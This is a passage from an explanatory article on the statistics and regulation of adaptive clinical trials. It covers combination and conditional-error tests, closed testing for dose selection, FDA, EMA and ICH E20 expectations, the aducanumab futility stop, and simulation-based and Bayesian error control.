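Survival trials can violate the assumption that second-stage data are independent of the information used to redesign the trial, because patients from the first stage may still be alive at the interim analysis and die during the second. If the organisers can see whose tumours are shrinking, they can partly predict those later deaths. The FDA notes that using such predictions to redesign the trial can inflate the error rate.

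### Changes that nobody planned

A combination test still requires the organisers to have planned two stages. Hans-Helge Müller and Helmut Schäfer showed in 2001 how to redesign a trial that had no such plan. At any point, a statistician calculates the probability, given the data so far, that the original test would reject the null hypothesis if the drug did nothing. The organisers may then replace the rest of the trial with any design whose chance of a false positive, given the same data, is no higher. Koning and van Meer track the original test's probability of rejection in the same way in their anytime-valid version of an ordinary test.

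Suppose a trial with 200 patients had no planned interim analysis, but somebody checks the data after 100 and finds a p-value of 0.10. The chance that the original test will end in a false positive is then 6.8%. This matches the inverse normal figure because, with two equal stages, Z is the ordinary z-score for all the patients. The organisers may therefore test new patients at the 6.8% level, however many they enrol. If the true effect equals the estimate so far, enrolling the planned 100 more patients would give a 42% chance of success, enrolling 200 more would give 63%, and enrolling 400 more would give 86%.

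*A general statistical principle for changing a design any time* (2004) lists other changes that the method permits, including extra interim analyses, a new spending function and a different outcome measure. The organisers may also use the data to decide when to make the change.

The organisers can also repeat this step. Instead of running a single final test at 6.8%, they could use 6.8% as the level for a new two-stage combination test. Under Fisher's rule, another p-value of 0.10 would leave a level of 12.7% for a third stage. Brannath and Fischer describe how the organisers can add as many stages as they want, provided they fix each stage's design, and the rule for combining it with later stages, before its data arrive.

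The method needs an original plan precise enough to calculate the conditional probability. Nuisance parameters, such as the response rate in the control group, make the calculation harder because the probability may depend on their values, and the new design has to respect the limit for every possible value. Brannath and Fischer consider it an advantage of e-values that they can work with less information about how the data behave under the null hypothesis.

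### Selecting doses and subgroups

Organisers who start with two doses and continue with the better one have two chances of getting a good result by luck. If they can also choose the size of the second stage and then use the ordinary test at the 2.5% level, the worst-case error rate is 8.9%, according to Graf and colleagues.

Closed testing accounts for choosing a dose after seeing the data. With two doses, A and B, the statistician tests a null hypothesis for each dose and the joint hypothesis that neither works. The organisers may claim that dose A works only if they reject both "A does not work" and "neither dose works", each at the 2.5% level. If neither dose works, any false claim requires rejecting the joint hypothesis. If only A is useless, a false claim requires rejecting the hypothesis about A. In both cases, the chance of a false claim is at most 2.5%. The same reasoning covers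 any number of doses, so closed testing gives strong control of the familywise error rate.

To allow changes between stages, the statistician applies a combination test to each of these hypotheses. Suppose dose A has a first-stage p-value of 0.10 and dose B has 0.40. A simple p-value for the joint hypothesis that neither dose works is twice the smaller one, or 0.20. The organisers drop B, and the second-stage data give a p-value of 0.01 for A. This is also a valid second-stage p-value for the joint hypothesis, because if neither dose works, then A doesn't work.

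| Hypothesis | First stage | Second stage | Combined z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does not work | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.55 |
| Neither dose works | 0.20 | 0.01 | 2.24 |

Both scores exceed 1.96, so the organisers can claim that dose A works. If they had started with four doses, the first-stage p-value for "no dose works" would have been four times 0.10, or 0.40. The combined score would have been 1.82, too low to support the claim.

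*Optimizing subgroup selection in two‐stage adaptive enrichment and umbrella designs* uses the same method for two subgroups of patients, with one hypothesis for each and one for both together. In an overview of the field, Hellmich shows that organisers can even add hypotheses after the interim analysis without losing strong control.

Many trials use a simpler method. The organisers of a trial of indacaterol, a drug for chronic lung disease, began with four doses and selected two. They pooled the data from both stages and applied a standard correction for more comparisons than they made. This method controlled the error rate because they had fixed the sample sizes in advance. They acknowledged that it was somewhat conservative but said it had "the merit of simplicity".

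### What has to be fixed in advance

For the mathematics to hold, the organisers must fix the null hypotheses, the overall error rate, the design and test for the first stage, and the rule for combining the stages, including any weights and early stopping limits, before the trial. Under the Müller-Schäfer principle, they can fix a complete ordinary design instead of a combination rule. They must design the second stage before its data arrive, but they don't have to specify before the trial what would prompt a change or what the change would be.

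For some adaptive designs, statisticians assume one fixed rule for adapting the trial, calculate the error rate under it, and set the thresholds to match. If the organisers depart from the rule, that calculation no longer applies. *Graph Based, Adaptive, Multiarm, Multiple Endpoint, Two‐Stage Designs* contrasts these designs with combination and conditional-error methods, which do not depend on knowing the rule.

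Regulators ask for more than the mathematics requires, partly to guard against unplanned use of the results. FDA wants the protocol to contain both the statistical test and the rule for changing the sample size, and it strongly discourages unplanned changes made without consulting it first. ICH also asks for the anticipated rule, but recommends tests that remain valid if the organisers depart from it. For example, they might plan to continue with the more effective of two doses, then discover an unexpected safety problem with the higher one.

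A trial can change even its rules for making changes without breaking the false-positive limit, as long as the new rules stay within the conditional error left by the old ones. Someone has to calculate that conditional error before the next patients' results come in.

### What the flexibility costs

In 2003 two groups of statisticians independently concluded that adaptive sample sizes are inefficient. Tsiatis and Mehta (2003), in *On the inefficiency of the adaptive design for monitoring clinical trials*, proved that a standard group-sequential test can improve uniformly on designs that set the sample size from the observed treatment difference. Christopher Jennison and Bruce Turnbull found that tests adjusted for such changes in sample size performed considerably worse than group-sequential tests.

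*Efficient adaptive designs with mid-course sample size adjustment in clinical trials* (2011) summarises Tsiatis and Mehta's explanation that the adjusted statistics are not sufficient. A sufficient statistic keeps all the information in the data about the treatment effect. When outcomes are normally distributed and the sample size is known, the overall difference between the groups is sufficient. A combination test also uses the stage each patient belonged to, which adds no further information about the drug.

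The loss of information is often modest, and there is none if organisers keep to the planned stage sizes. If they planned two stages of 100 patients but enrolled 400 in the second, the equally weighted inverse normal test on all 500 patients would be as informative as an ordinary test on 450.

Better designs can also reduce the loss. *Optimal monotone conditional error functions* (2024) builds on a method for finding the conditional error function that needs the fewest patients on average for a chosen conditional power. *Efficient adaptive designs* shows that organisers can keep an efficient likelihood-ratio statistic if they account for how the adaptation changes its distribution. But that distribution depends on the rule for adapting, so they would have to commit to a rule.

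Tsiatis and Mehta's argument is convincing for changes that organisers can foresee. If they already know they would want 400 more patients after a weak first stage, they could plan a larger group-sequential trial that stops early when the drug does well. The argument is much less convincing when something unexpected prompts the change, because no one could have designed the better group-sequential trial beforehand.

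Carl-Fredrik Burman and Christian Sonesson objected in 2006 that these tests do not give every patient equal weight. *Two-Stage Design with Sample Size Re-estimation Using gsDesign* (2026) explains that the combination test controls the error rate by giving later observations less weight if the sample grows. If the second stage has 400 patients instead of the planned 100, each one counts half as much as a first-stage patient. If the second stage is smaller than planned, each of its patients counts for more.

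In an extreme example, organisers plan two stages of 100 pairs of patients, with one patient in each pair given the new treatment. After the first stage, the new treatment is slightly behind, with a z-score of −0.4. The organisers then cut the second stage to a single pair, which happens to show a very large advantage for the new treatment, with a z-score of 3.2. The equally weighted rule gives a combined z-score of 1.98, which is enough to declare a benefit, even though the average over all 101 pairs favours the old treatment.

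The false-positive rate is still 2.5% because such a lucky pair is very rare, but few doctors would accept the conclusion. Organisers can avoid this problem by also requiring the ordinary test on all patients to be significant, though this reduces the trial's power. Alternatively, they could use only the ordinary test and enlarge the trial only after promising results, as in the proof that Broberg cites.

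### Which claim the evidence supports

A combination test tests whether the null hypothesis was true in both stages, so a rejection is evidence that it was false in at least one of them. This answers the investigators' question if they studied the same outcome in the same kind of patient throughout, but it may not if they changed the patients or the outcome halfway.

Suppose the first stage enrols all patients and gives a p-value of 0.50, and the second enrols only those with a certain genetic marker and gives 0.005. Fisher's rule rejects the null hypothesis. But the result is no evidence that the drug works for patients without the marker, because all the evidence for the drug came from patients with it. Similarly, organisers who switch the outcome they measure from survival to tumour shrinkage can keep the false-positive rate at 2.5% and still learn very little about survival.

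Closed testing solves this for claims the organisers named at the start, because each claim has its own p-value in each stage. ICH therefore asks that the protocol define every effect the trial might end up measuring and that each be clinically relevant. A claim added at the interim analysis is harder to support, because the first-stage results may have suggested it. An ordinary p-value from the first-stage patients can't count as evidence for that claim, so it has to rest on the patients who enrol afterwards.

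## What regulators require to be fixed in advance

Combination tests keep the false-positive rate at 2.5% only if the organisers chose the test before seeing the data. Regulators read about a trial after it has ended, when they may be unable to tell whether the organisers chose the test in advance or to suit the results. So they ask for a dated record of the plan and want the people who run the trial not to know the interim results.

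### How the agencies came to accept adaptive trials

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published a reflection paper on adaptive designs in 2007. According to *Adaptive designs in clinical trials*, EMA requires companies to specify the interim analysis and the method of error control in advance, but not the complete rule for adapting. A company needs the complete rule to calculate the trial's power or the bias in its results, but can often prove that the error rate is controlled without it.

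FDA was more cautious at first. Its 2010 draft guidance had a "well-understood" class, which included group-sequential trials, and a "less well-understood" class, which included designs that use the interim difference between treatments to choose a dose or enlarge the trial. Combination tests had existed for 16 years by then. FDA's device centre issued separate guidance in 2016, and in 2019 FDA replaced the 2010 draft with final guidance that dropped the two classes.

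FDA now distinguishes designs mainly by the data they use. A non-comparative analysis does not use information about who received which treatment. A check of this kind, on the combined outcomes of both groups, led the organisers of the eliprodil trial to add 50 patients. An analysis is comparative if it separates the groups, even if they are labelled only A and B. Comparative analyses need much stronger safeguards because they show whether one group is doing better.

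A company that runs one trial for several regions has to satisfy several agencies. *Moving towards harmonisation for (confirmatory) trials with an adaptive design* (Petavy and Rerhou Rantell, 2025) gives this as the reason for a common guideline, ICH's E20. ICH endorsed a draft for public comment in June 2025. In September, FDA published the ICH text, marked "Not for implementation".

ICH did not adopt E20 at its June 2026 meeting. The only final guideline in Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026) is an annex on good clinical practice. Eglovitch (2026), in *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*, does not include E20 among the dozen other guidelines on which ICH reported progress. ICH adopted a guideline on stability testing in November 2026, according to RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released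 soon*, but whether it also adopted E20 then is unconfirmed. Until ICH finalises E20, the agencies' own guidance remains in force.

### What goes into the protocol

Under the first of E20's five principles, ICH expects a company to have narrowed down the dose, the patients and the outcome in earlier studies, and to adapt only what is still uncertain. If a company has tested a range of doses and can't decide between two, it may take both into the main trial and drop one halfway. But both doses may be wrong if it skipped the earlier study, and an adaptive trial won't fix that. ICH also wants few adaptations in each trial, because separate trials give researchers time to think about one result before designing the next study.

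The second principle is planning. The protocol has to cover most of the items below, and each has its own purpose:

| What the company fixes | Why |
|---|---|
| Number and timing of interim analyses | Looks timed to suit the results add false positives, and very early looks often select the wrong dose |
| Thresholds for early success, or the rule for combining stages | Nobody can establish the error rate without them |
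| The anticipated rule for adapting | The company can calculate power and expected size, and the monitoring committee can object before the trial starts |
| The doses, populations and effects that might be selected | The final claim then answers a question that mattered before the data came in |
| Smallest and largest sample size | The trial collects enough safety data and does not grow until a trivial effect is significant |
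| Method of estimating the effect and its confidence interval | Ordinary estimates tend to be too high after early stopping or selection |
| Who sees the interim results | People who know them may run the trial differently |

A written rule for adapting is useful even when the test would be valid without one. Suppose a company enlarges a trial and says it chose the new sample size using only the combined outcomes of both groups. If the protocol contains the formula, a regulator can recalculate the size from those outcomes and check that it matches. Without the formula, the company would find it hard to show that nobody had looked at the difference between the groups before choosing the size.

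The third principle, limiting erroneous conclusions, covers more than false positives. A trial that stops early for success has fewer patients and a shorter follow-up, so it may miss a rare side effect. For a vaccine or a long-term treatment for a mild condition, that risk can rule out early looks. Enlarging a trial can make an effect statistically significant even if it is too small for doctors to care about. With four times as many patients, an observed effect half as large is enough for significance.

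ICH is particularly wary of designs that send more patients to whichever treatment is ahead. Suppose a useless drug and a control each get 100 patients in the first half of a trial, and 30% of both groups recover. By chance the drug looks slightly better, so in the second half it gets 150 patients and the control gets 50. General care has also improved by then, so 50% of both groups recover. Overall, 105 of 250 patients on the drug recover (42%), but only 55 of 150 on the control (37%). The drug seems to help because more of its patients arrived later, when care was better. The organisers can avoid this by changing the allocation only once or a few times, comparing the groups within each stage, and combining the stages with weights chosen beforehand.

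### Estimates that are too high

Error control doesn't make the estimated benefit accurate, so reliable estimation is a separate principle. For example, if a drug's true effect would give an ordinary trial 90% power, the z-score halfway through averages 2.29. If the trial may stop at that point when the z-score reaches the O'Brien-Fleming threshold of 2.96, every trial that stops there overestimates the effect by at least 29%. About a quarter of trials would stop halfway, and they would overestimate the effect by 55% on average. Averaged over all trials, including those that continue to the end, the estimate is 7% too high.

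Selection has a similar effect. In a human papillomavirus vaccine trial described in FDA's guidance, the organisers began with three formulations and chose one at an interim analysis. If the three are equally good, the group mean for the one that looks best will overstate its true value by 0.85 standard errors on average. Patients who enrol after the choice give an unbiased estimate, but the final analysis also includes the earlier patients.

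ICH wants the main estimate to have little or no bias, and prefers methods that correct for bias where such methods exist. It also asks companies to report how much the estimate varies, because removing bias can make the estimate less precise. A doctor weighing a benefit against a side effect needs to know the size of the benefit, which a valid p-value doesn't provide.

### Who may see the interim results

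The last principle is trial integrity. If investigators hear that a drug is doing badly, they may enrol fewer patients or different ones, and patients may drop out. No statistical method can correct for this, because nobody knows how people would have behaved without the news.

Most large trials already have an independent data monitoring committee that monitors patients' safety. ICH wants such a committee to handle any adaptation that uses a comparison of the treatments. Its members should come from outside the company and have no conflict of interest or other role in the trial, and at least one should be a statistician who knows adaptive designs. A separate statistical group, also independent of the company, analyses the data and prepares the committee's reports, and ideally only this group and the committee see the comparison.

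The committee sends its recommendation to designated company staff who don't work on the trial. They might learn that the trial should continue, or that it should enrol 300 more patients, but they don't see the results so far. The main exception is when the committee recommends stopping the trial, because the company may need the results to decide whether to stop. If a company wants earlier access for some of its staff, it has to say why in advance and keep a record of who saw what.

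Even the recommendation can reveal the interim result, because anyone who knows the formula can work backwards from the new sample size. Suppose a trial plans two stages of 100 patients each, and its rule is to resize the second stage to bring conditional power to 80%, assuming that the drug works as well as it has so far. With an equally weighted combination test, a second stage of 331 patients would mean that the interim z-score was 1.28, and a second stage of 158 would mean that it was 1.60.

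ICH suggests rules that allow only a few sample sizes, so that many different interim results lead to the same announcement. The company can also put the exact rule in a confidential appendix and tell hospitals only that recruitment will continue. These measures make leaks less likely but can't rule them out, so regulators also compare the patients and results before and after the interim analysis. An unexplained difference can count against the trial even if the trial's p-value is valid.

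In some trials, patients and doctors know who is getting which treatment, for example when one group has surgery. ICH still wants nobody involved to see the totals for each group, because a doctor who knows how 20 patients did knows much less than someone who has seen the results for 500.

### Aducanumab

Stopping for futility is usually a matter of judgement. A committee may want to continue a trial with a weak main result because the drug has few side effects or another outcome looks good, and only a non-binding rule allows this. A binding rule lowers the threshold for success, but the reduction can be tiny. If a trial has to stop whenever the new treatment is behind halfway through, the final threshold falls from 1.960 to about 1.955, though stricter stopping rules lower it further.

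Neither kind of rule guarantees a good decision. The drug company Biogen tested aducanumab, an antibody that removes amyloid deposits from the brain, in two trials of people with Alzheimer's disease, EMERGE and ENGAGE. The trials had the same design, and each compared two doses with a placebo over 18 months in about 1,640 patients. Biogen planned to run a futility analysis after about half the patients had had time to finish. It predicted the remaining results by pooling the effects seen in the two trials, assuming that the drug worked equally well in both.

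The predicted results were poor, and in March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials. But patients had continued to attend appointments for about three months after the cut-off for the analysis. With the extra data, patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo in EMERGE (two-sided p = 0.012), but 2% more in ENGAGE. Biogen announced in October 2019 that it would apply for approval.

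Pre-specification settled some of the argument. Biogen had named the main outcome and the statistical test in advance, so it could not have picked whichever outcome looked best. The futility analysis also gave little reason to distrust EMERGE's p-value, since it only added a way for the trial to fail.

The plan did not specify what to conclude from one positive and one negative trial. If a drug does nothing, two independent trials at the 2.5% level have a 4.9% chance of producing at least one positive result and a 0.06% chance of producing two. Biogen argued that more patients in EMERGE had received the full high dose, because it had raised the dose for carriers of a risk gene partway through the trials. This explanation is plausible, but Biogen proposed it after the trials had given different results. Testing it properly would have required new patients.

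The futility rule also failed. It assumed that the drug had the same effect in both trials, but their results were already diverging. Fixing this assumption in advance prevented Biogen from choosing it to suit the results, but did not make it true. Because the trials ended early, only about 2,000 of the roughly 3,300 patients had had time to complete 18 months, which made the disagreement between the trials harder to resolve.

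In November 2020 FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. FDA approved the drug in June 2021 under an accelerated procedure, because it removed amyloid and FDA judged this reasonably likely to help patients. EMA's committee recommended refusal that December. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

When a trial is stopped for success, results can also keep arriving between the interim analysis and the end of the trial. In its draft, ICH asks companies to report both the interim analysis and the analysis of all the data, and to investigate any important difference between them. It does not ask for this after stops for futility, where the problem with aducanumab arose.

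### What EMA accepted and refused

Companies can ask EMA for scientific advice on a planned trial. *Adaptive clinical trial designs for European marketing authorization* (Elsäßer, Regnstrom and colleagues, 2014) reviewed EMA's advice letters from January 2007 to May 2012 and found 59 proposals for adaptive trials. EMA accepted 15, accepted another 32 if the company dealt with EMA's concerns, and did not accept 12. In 44 cases the adaptive trial was to be the only pivotal one, so approval would have depended largely on it.

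The most common proposal, in 43 of the 59 trials, was to reassess the sample size. Nineteen had plans to drop treatment groups, and five had plans to narrow the population. EMA raised concerns about control of the false-positive rate in 19 letters, about a third of the total. The other frequent concerns, according to Elsäßer and colleagues, were poor justification for the adaptation and possible bias.

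*Adaptive designs in clinical trials* followed up the 59 trials in 2016 but could trace only 31, of which 30 had started and 23 had ended. Nine had shown a significant effect on the main outcome, and four had supported an approval. One of the four had begun with four treatment regimens and a placebo for infants with haemangiomas (benign growths of blood vessels). Two other trials had stopped under their planned futility rules, one after more than four years.

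EMA's advice seems to have influenced some companies. Public trial registries still listed adaptive elements for six of the seven traced designs that EMA had accepted outright and only seven of the 17 it had accepted conditionally, but also for five of the seven it had not accepted. The advice doesn't bind companies, some had asked for it after their trials began, and a registry may list a different adaptation from the one EMA objected to.

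Many of the planned adaptations changed little. In the 21 trials with both planned and final sample sizes available, the two were nearly always close, even where the company had wanted the option to change the size. One exception shrank from 1,566 patients to 1,202. There are few trials here, nearly half are missing, and they date from a period when companies and regulators were still learning the methods. They do show that EMA would accept a confirmatory adaptive trial early on, though it usually wanted changes first.

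### Who has to justify what

ICH's draft guideline would require companies to give a clear and compelling justification for an adaptive design and to compare it with alternatives, including non-adaptive ones. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that this was the main complaint in the 22 comments EMA received. EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, supported the guideline overall but objected that companies "should not be constantly challenged to justify adaptive designs". It argued that no one is certain of their assumptions before a trial, and that an adaptive design is a way to deal with that uncertainty. A group of industry statisticians added that even a standard group-sequential trial might need more documentation than before.

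Berry Consultants, a company that designs adaptive trials, criticised the draft for weighing some risks and neglecting others. The criticism has some merit, because a fixed sample size is also a guess. If it is too low, hundreds of patients may take part in a trial that can't answer its question. ICH does list the advantages of adaptation, such as exposing fewer patients to an inferior treatment, but a company has to compare designs and explain its choice beforehand only if it wants to adapt.

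Still, some of the extra work is reasonable. An interim look at the treatment difference produces information that can leak, and a regulator may be unable to detect the leak afterwards. A conventional trial without such looks doesn't have that problem. The amount of work could depend on the adaptation, so that one planned futility check needs only a paragraph, while a trial that may change its dose, population and size needs a full comparison. ACRO, which represents companies that run trials for others, proposed scaling the work in this way, partly to help small firms.

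Other comments in EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs* asked for explicit recognition of platform trials, which can add new treatments as they run, and basket trials, which test one drug in several diseases. ACRO also wanted the guideline to address machine-learning modelling, and suggested evaluating it under the same principles of pre-specification and statistical rigour.

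## Showing by simulation how a design behaves

Some trials adapt in so many ways that nobody can derive their false-positive rate from a formula. In PREVAIL II, an Ebola trial, investigators planned to analyse the results after every two patients and could act on them once each group had 12. They would judge the drug by the Bayesian probability that it reduced deaths. For a design like this, the sponsor writes the trial as a computer program, runs it thousands of times on simulated patients, and counts how often a useless drug passes. The false-positive rate, power, expected sample size and bias are among the design's operating characteristics, which describe how it behaves over repeated use.

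### From a protocol to a simulation report

The sponsor starts with a data model, a set of rules for generating patients' outcomes. In a simple model, each patient dies with a fixed probability that depends only on the treatment. The simulation also needs operational details, such as how fast patients enrol and how long their results take. *Designing and evaluating advanced adaptive randomised clinical trials* (Granholm, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) works through a trial of three treatments, starting from a scenario in which 25% of patients die whichever treatment they get. The first analysis comes when 500 patients have results. By then the trial has enrolled 700, so if it stops there, the results of the other 200 can still change the answer.

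Next, the sponsor chooses scenarios. In a null scenario the drug does nothing, but other quantities can still vary. FDA gives the example of a cancer that kills half of patients within six months. The trial compares death rates at two years, and the null hypothesis is that they are equal for the drug and the placebo. That shared rate is a nuisance parameter, and it could be anything from 0 to 100%. If medical experts can rule out rates below 75%, the sponsor might simulate 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 99%.

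The choice matters even for a simple test. Suppose each group has 40 patients, and the sponsor uses the same z-test as in the lymphoma example, with a threshold of 1.96. The calculation is easy enough here to do exactly, without simulation:

| Two-year mortality in both groups | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 75% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 2.6% |
| 85% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 2.9% |
| 95% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 0.05% |

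The bell curve is a poor approximation when very few patients survive, and the error rate peaks at about 3.0% when mortality is 91%. At 99% mortality, so few patients survive in either group that a significant difference is almost impossible. A sponsor that simulated only mortality rates of 75%, 95% and 99% would have found no problem.

If the trial's actual mortality turned out to be 50%, far outside the grid, FDA would require more simulations before accepting the result.

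The sponsor also simulates trials of drugs that work, to estimate power, average trial size and duration, and the bias in the estimated effect. ICH wants the same figures for a benchmark design, such as a non-adaptive or group-sequential trial. It also warns against relying on averages. A design that needs 500 patients on average might need 300 in most runs and 1,300 in a few.

The regulator receives all this in a report before the trial starts. ICH's draft lists 11 items for the report, including the questions the simulations should answer, the evidence for the chosen scenarios, the number of runs and the limits of the simulations. If the sponsor wrote its own software, ICH also wants the code, instructions for running it and the seed, which is the number that starts the random-number generator. With these, a regulator can reproduce every simulated patient. The report should also describe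 a few individual simulated trials from start to finish, so that readers can see what decisions the rules would lead to.

### How many runs are enough

A simulated error rate is an estimate. If the true rate is 2.5%, the estimate's standard error after N runs is √(0.025 × 0.975/N). With 10,000 runs this is 0.16 percentage points, and 95% of simulation studies will give an estimate between about 2.2% and 2.8%. With 100,000 runs the range is 2.4% to 2.6%.

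If a design's true false-positive rate is 2.6%, it has about a one-in-four chance of appearing to meet the 2.5% limit in 10,000 simulation runs, but only about a 2% chance in 100,000. FDA considers 100,000 runs per scenario sufficient in most cases, and accepts 10,000 if the grid of scenarios is particularly fine and every estimate is below the limit. Estimates of power usually need less precision, because the difference between 89% and 90% power matters little.

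The more scenarios a sponsor simulates, the more likely it is that at least one will show a high error rate by chance. If a sponsor simulates 100 null scenarios 10,000 times each, and every scenario's true error rate is exactly 2.5%, the highest estimate will typically be about 2.9%. A single high estimate may therefore be due to chance, and the sponsor can check it by rerunning that scenario with more simulated trials and a new seed. But a sponsor that reran only its bad results, and stopped when they looked better, would be repeating the mistake of testing a trial's data again and again until the result was significant.

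### Tuning a Bayesian rule

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which says how probable each possible drug effect is before the trial. The data turn it into a posterior distribution, which gives the probabilities afterwards. A trial can then declare success if

Pr(d > a) > c,

where d is the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the probability required.

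To calibrate such a rule to the Type I error rate, the sponsor usually sets a to zero and looks for a value of c that keeps false positives at 2.5%. In the simplest case this takes no simulation. If the prior treats all effects as equally plausible and the data are normally distributed, the posterior probability of a benefit is Φ(z), so requiring 97.5% is the same as requiring a z-score of 1.96. With five looks at that level, a useless drug has about a 7% chance of success. Raising c to 99.2% at each look, which is equivalent to Pocock's z-score threshold of 2.413, brings this back to 2.5%.

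For a more complicated trial with one drug, the sponsor can simulate null trials, record the highest posterior probability each reaches at any look, and set the threshold c so that only 2.5% of them exceed it. The sponsor repeats this for every null scenario and uses the highest c.

The sponsor can also leave c alone and use a sceptical prior, which treats large effects as unlikely. Suppose a trial has five equally spaced looks, and the prior carries as much weight as the patients added at one look would if they showed no effect. Reaching 97.5% then takes a z-score of 2.77 at the first look and 2.15 at the last, because the prior counts for less as patients arrive. The sponsor can strengthen the prior until the total error rate is 2.5%.

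### When FDA expects calibration

Under FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), calibration may be appropriate when a sponsor uses Bayesian methods to run a complex adaptive design, or when the prior expresses a lack of relevant information. If the prior instead brings in data from outside the trial, FDA may agree to judge the result by the posterior probability. For example, the main analysis of the phase 3 trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection that FDA approved in 2022, formally included data from the phase 2 trial.

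Calibration works badly with borrowed data. Suppose an earlier trial of the same size gave a z-score of 1.5, and the prior counts its patients in full. The posterior probability of a benefit then passes 97.5% when the new trial's z-score reaches only 1.27, which happens about 10% of the time when the drug is useless. To bring that rate back to 2.5%, the sponsor would have to raise c until the new trial again needed a z-score of 1.96, and the earlier patients would then contribute nothing to the verdict.

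For uncalibrated designs, FDA suggests measuring the probability of a correct decision, which is the share of successful trials in which the drug works. This depends on how many of the drugs entering trials work. Take 1,000 trials with 90% power and a 2.5% false-positive rate. If 500 of the drugs work, the trials will produce 450 true successes and about 12 false ones, so fewer than 3% of successes are wrong. If only 100 work, the trials will produce 90 true successes and about 22 false ones, so 20% of successes are wrong. FDA therefore wants sponsors to run simulations under pessimistic assumptions about the drug as well as under the prior they plan to use.

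Frank Harrell, a biostatistician, objects to calibration more generally. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) reports his argument that "wedding" Bayesian decisions to frequentist error rates causes confusion, and that decision-makers need the probability that the drug works given the data. A 2.5% error rate doesn't give them that probability. The posterior does, but only if the prior is sound, and the company running the trial proposes the prior. If approval would earn the company 50 times what a trial costs, it gains on average by testing a useless drug even at a 2.5% error rate. At 10%, approval only has to earn more than 10 times the cost. A Type I error limit holds whatever the prior, so it makes sense to keep the limit when the prior is used only to make the calculations work. When the prior brings in borrowed data, the limit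 defeats the purpose of borrowing, and the regulator has to examine the prior instead.

FDA announced the draft in the Federal Register (2026) on 12 January and took comments until 13 March. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*, reports that BIO, a biotechnology trade group, asked FDA to state more clearly when calibration is expected and when it is optional. As of early December 2026, FDA is not known to have issued a final version. The regulators in ICH have not fully agreed on the subject, according to a footnote in their draft on adaptive designs.

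### What a grid leaves out

A simulation on a grid gives no direct information about the points in between. For a long time, many statisticians thought this ruled out simulation as proof. A panel at a 2009 statistics meeting held by FDA and the Drug Information Association restated the view that "control of the type I error is unprovable by simulation". *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods* (Yang, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) quotes this from a later account by Andrew Grieve. It also quotes the EMA perspective in *Adaptive designs in clinical trials* (2018), which called for "a special need, justified from the context of the trial" before a sponsor relied on simulation alone, particularly if a design with a mathematical guarantee was available.

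FDA was more accommodating in 2019, accepting that sponsors commonly simulate a grid of plausible values and argue from the "totality of the evidence" that the error rate probably stays below the limit throughout. Sometimes a sponsor can strengthen the argument by showing that the error rate only rises, or only falls, as a parameter increases, so the worst case must be at one end of the parameter's range. The error rate doesn't always move in one direction, as the mortality table shows. In its draft, ICH asks sponsors to justify the grid's range and spacing, and expects extra justification for any design whose Type I error rate is estimated by simulation.

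How much evidence makes a sufficient "totality" is a matter of judgement. FDA has a programme of meetings for sponsors planning complex innovative designs, such as a trial in a rare childhood epilepsy that borrowed data from other epilepsies. According to Yang and colleagues, regulators asked for more simulations or scenarios in three of the five case studies in the programme's 2021 progress report. Five cases are too few to tell us much about how often this happens, but they do show that a sponsor can't be sure beforehand that its grid will satisfy the reviewers.

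Simulating a design at only a few well-chosen combinations of response rates can be badly misleading, as an example from Yang and colleagues shows. Their basket trial has four groups of 35 patients and a Bayesian model that shares information across groups, so that similar results reinforce each other. The trial declares success in a group if the posterior probability of a benefit there exceeds 85%. If the drug works in none of the groups, the false-positive rate is low, and the trial this design was based on had been tuned for that case. But if the drug works very well in one group and does nothing in the other three, the success in that group raises the estimates for the others. For some combinations of response rates, the upper limit on the familywise error rate was as high as 60%.

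### A bound between the points

Yang and colleagues developed Continuous Simulation Extension to cover the gaps between simulated points. They divide the range of possible parameters into small regions, called tiles, and simulate one point in each. They then use an inequality called the Tilt-Bound to calculate an upper limit on how much the error rate can rise between that point and the edges of its tile.

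Let θ₀ be the simulated point, a the error rate there, and θ another point in the same tile. The same trial data can occur at both points, but with different probabilities. Let L be the likelihood ratio, the probability of the data at θ divided by their probability at θ₀, and let F be 1 if a trial ends in a false positive and 0 otherwise. The error rate at θ is then the average of F × L over trials generated at θ₀, because multiplying by L gives each trial the weight it would have had at θ.

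Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product:

average(F × L) ≤ (average of Fᵖ)^(1/p) × (average of L^q)^(1/q),

for any p and q above 1 with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Since F is always 0 or 1, Fᵖ is the same as F, and its average is a. This gives the Tilt-Bound:

error rate at θ ≤ a^(1 − 1/q) × (average of L^q)^(1/q).

The second factor depends on the data model and the distance between the points, but not on the trial's rules. The bound holds for every q, so one can use the q that makes it smallest.

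The simplest case is a single normally distributed measurement with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean θ. The null hypothesis is that θ is zero or less, and the test rejects it if the measurement exceeds 1.96. If v is the distance from θ₀ to θ, the Tilt-Bound becomes

a^(1 − 1/q) × exp((q − 1)v²/2).

Suppose the simulated point is −0.25, where the error rate is 1.36%. The bound on the error rate at zero is 12% with q = 2 and 31% with q = 100. The lowest bound is 2.73%, with q at about 11.7. The true rate at zero is 2.5%, so this bound is only slightly too high. Pinsker's inequality, an older way of limiting how much a probability can change, gives 13.9% for the same case.

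Moving the points closer together tightens the bound further. From a simulated point at −0.05, the bound at zero is 2.55%. Larger trials need finer grids because, with more patients, a small difference in response rates changes the probability of the data more.

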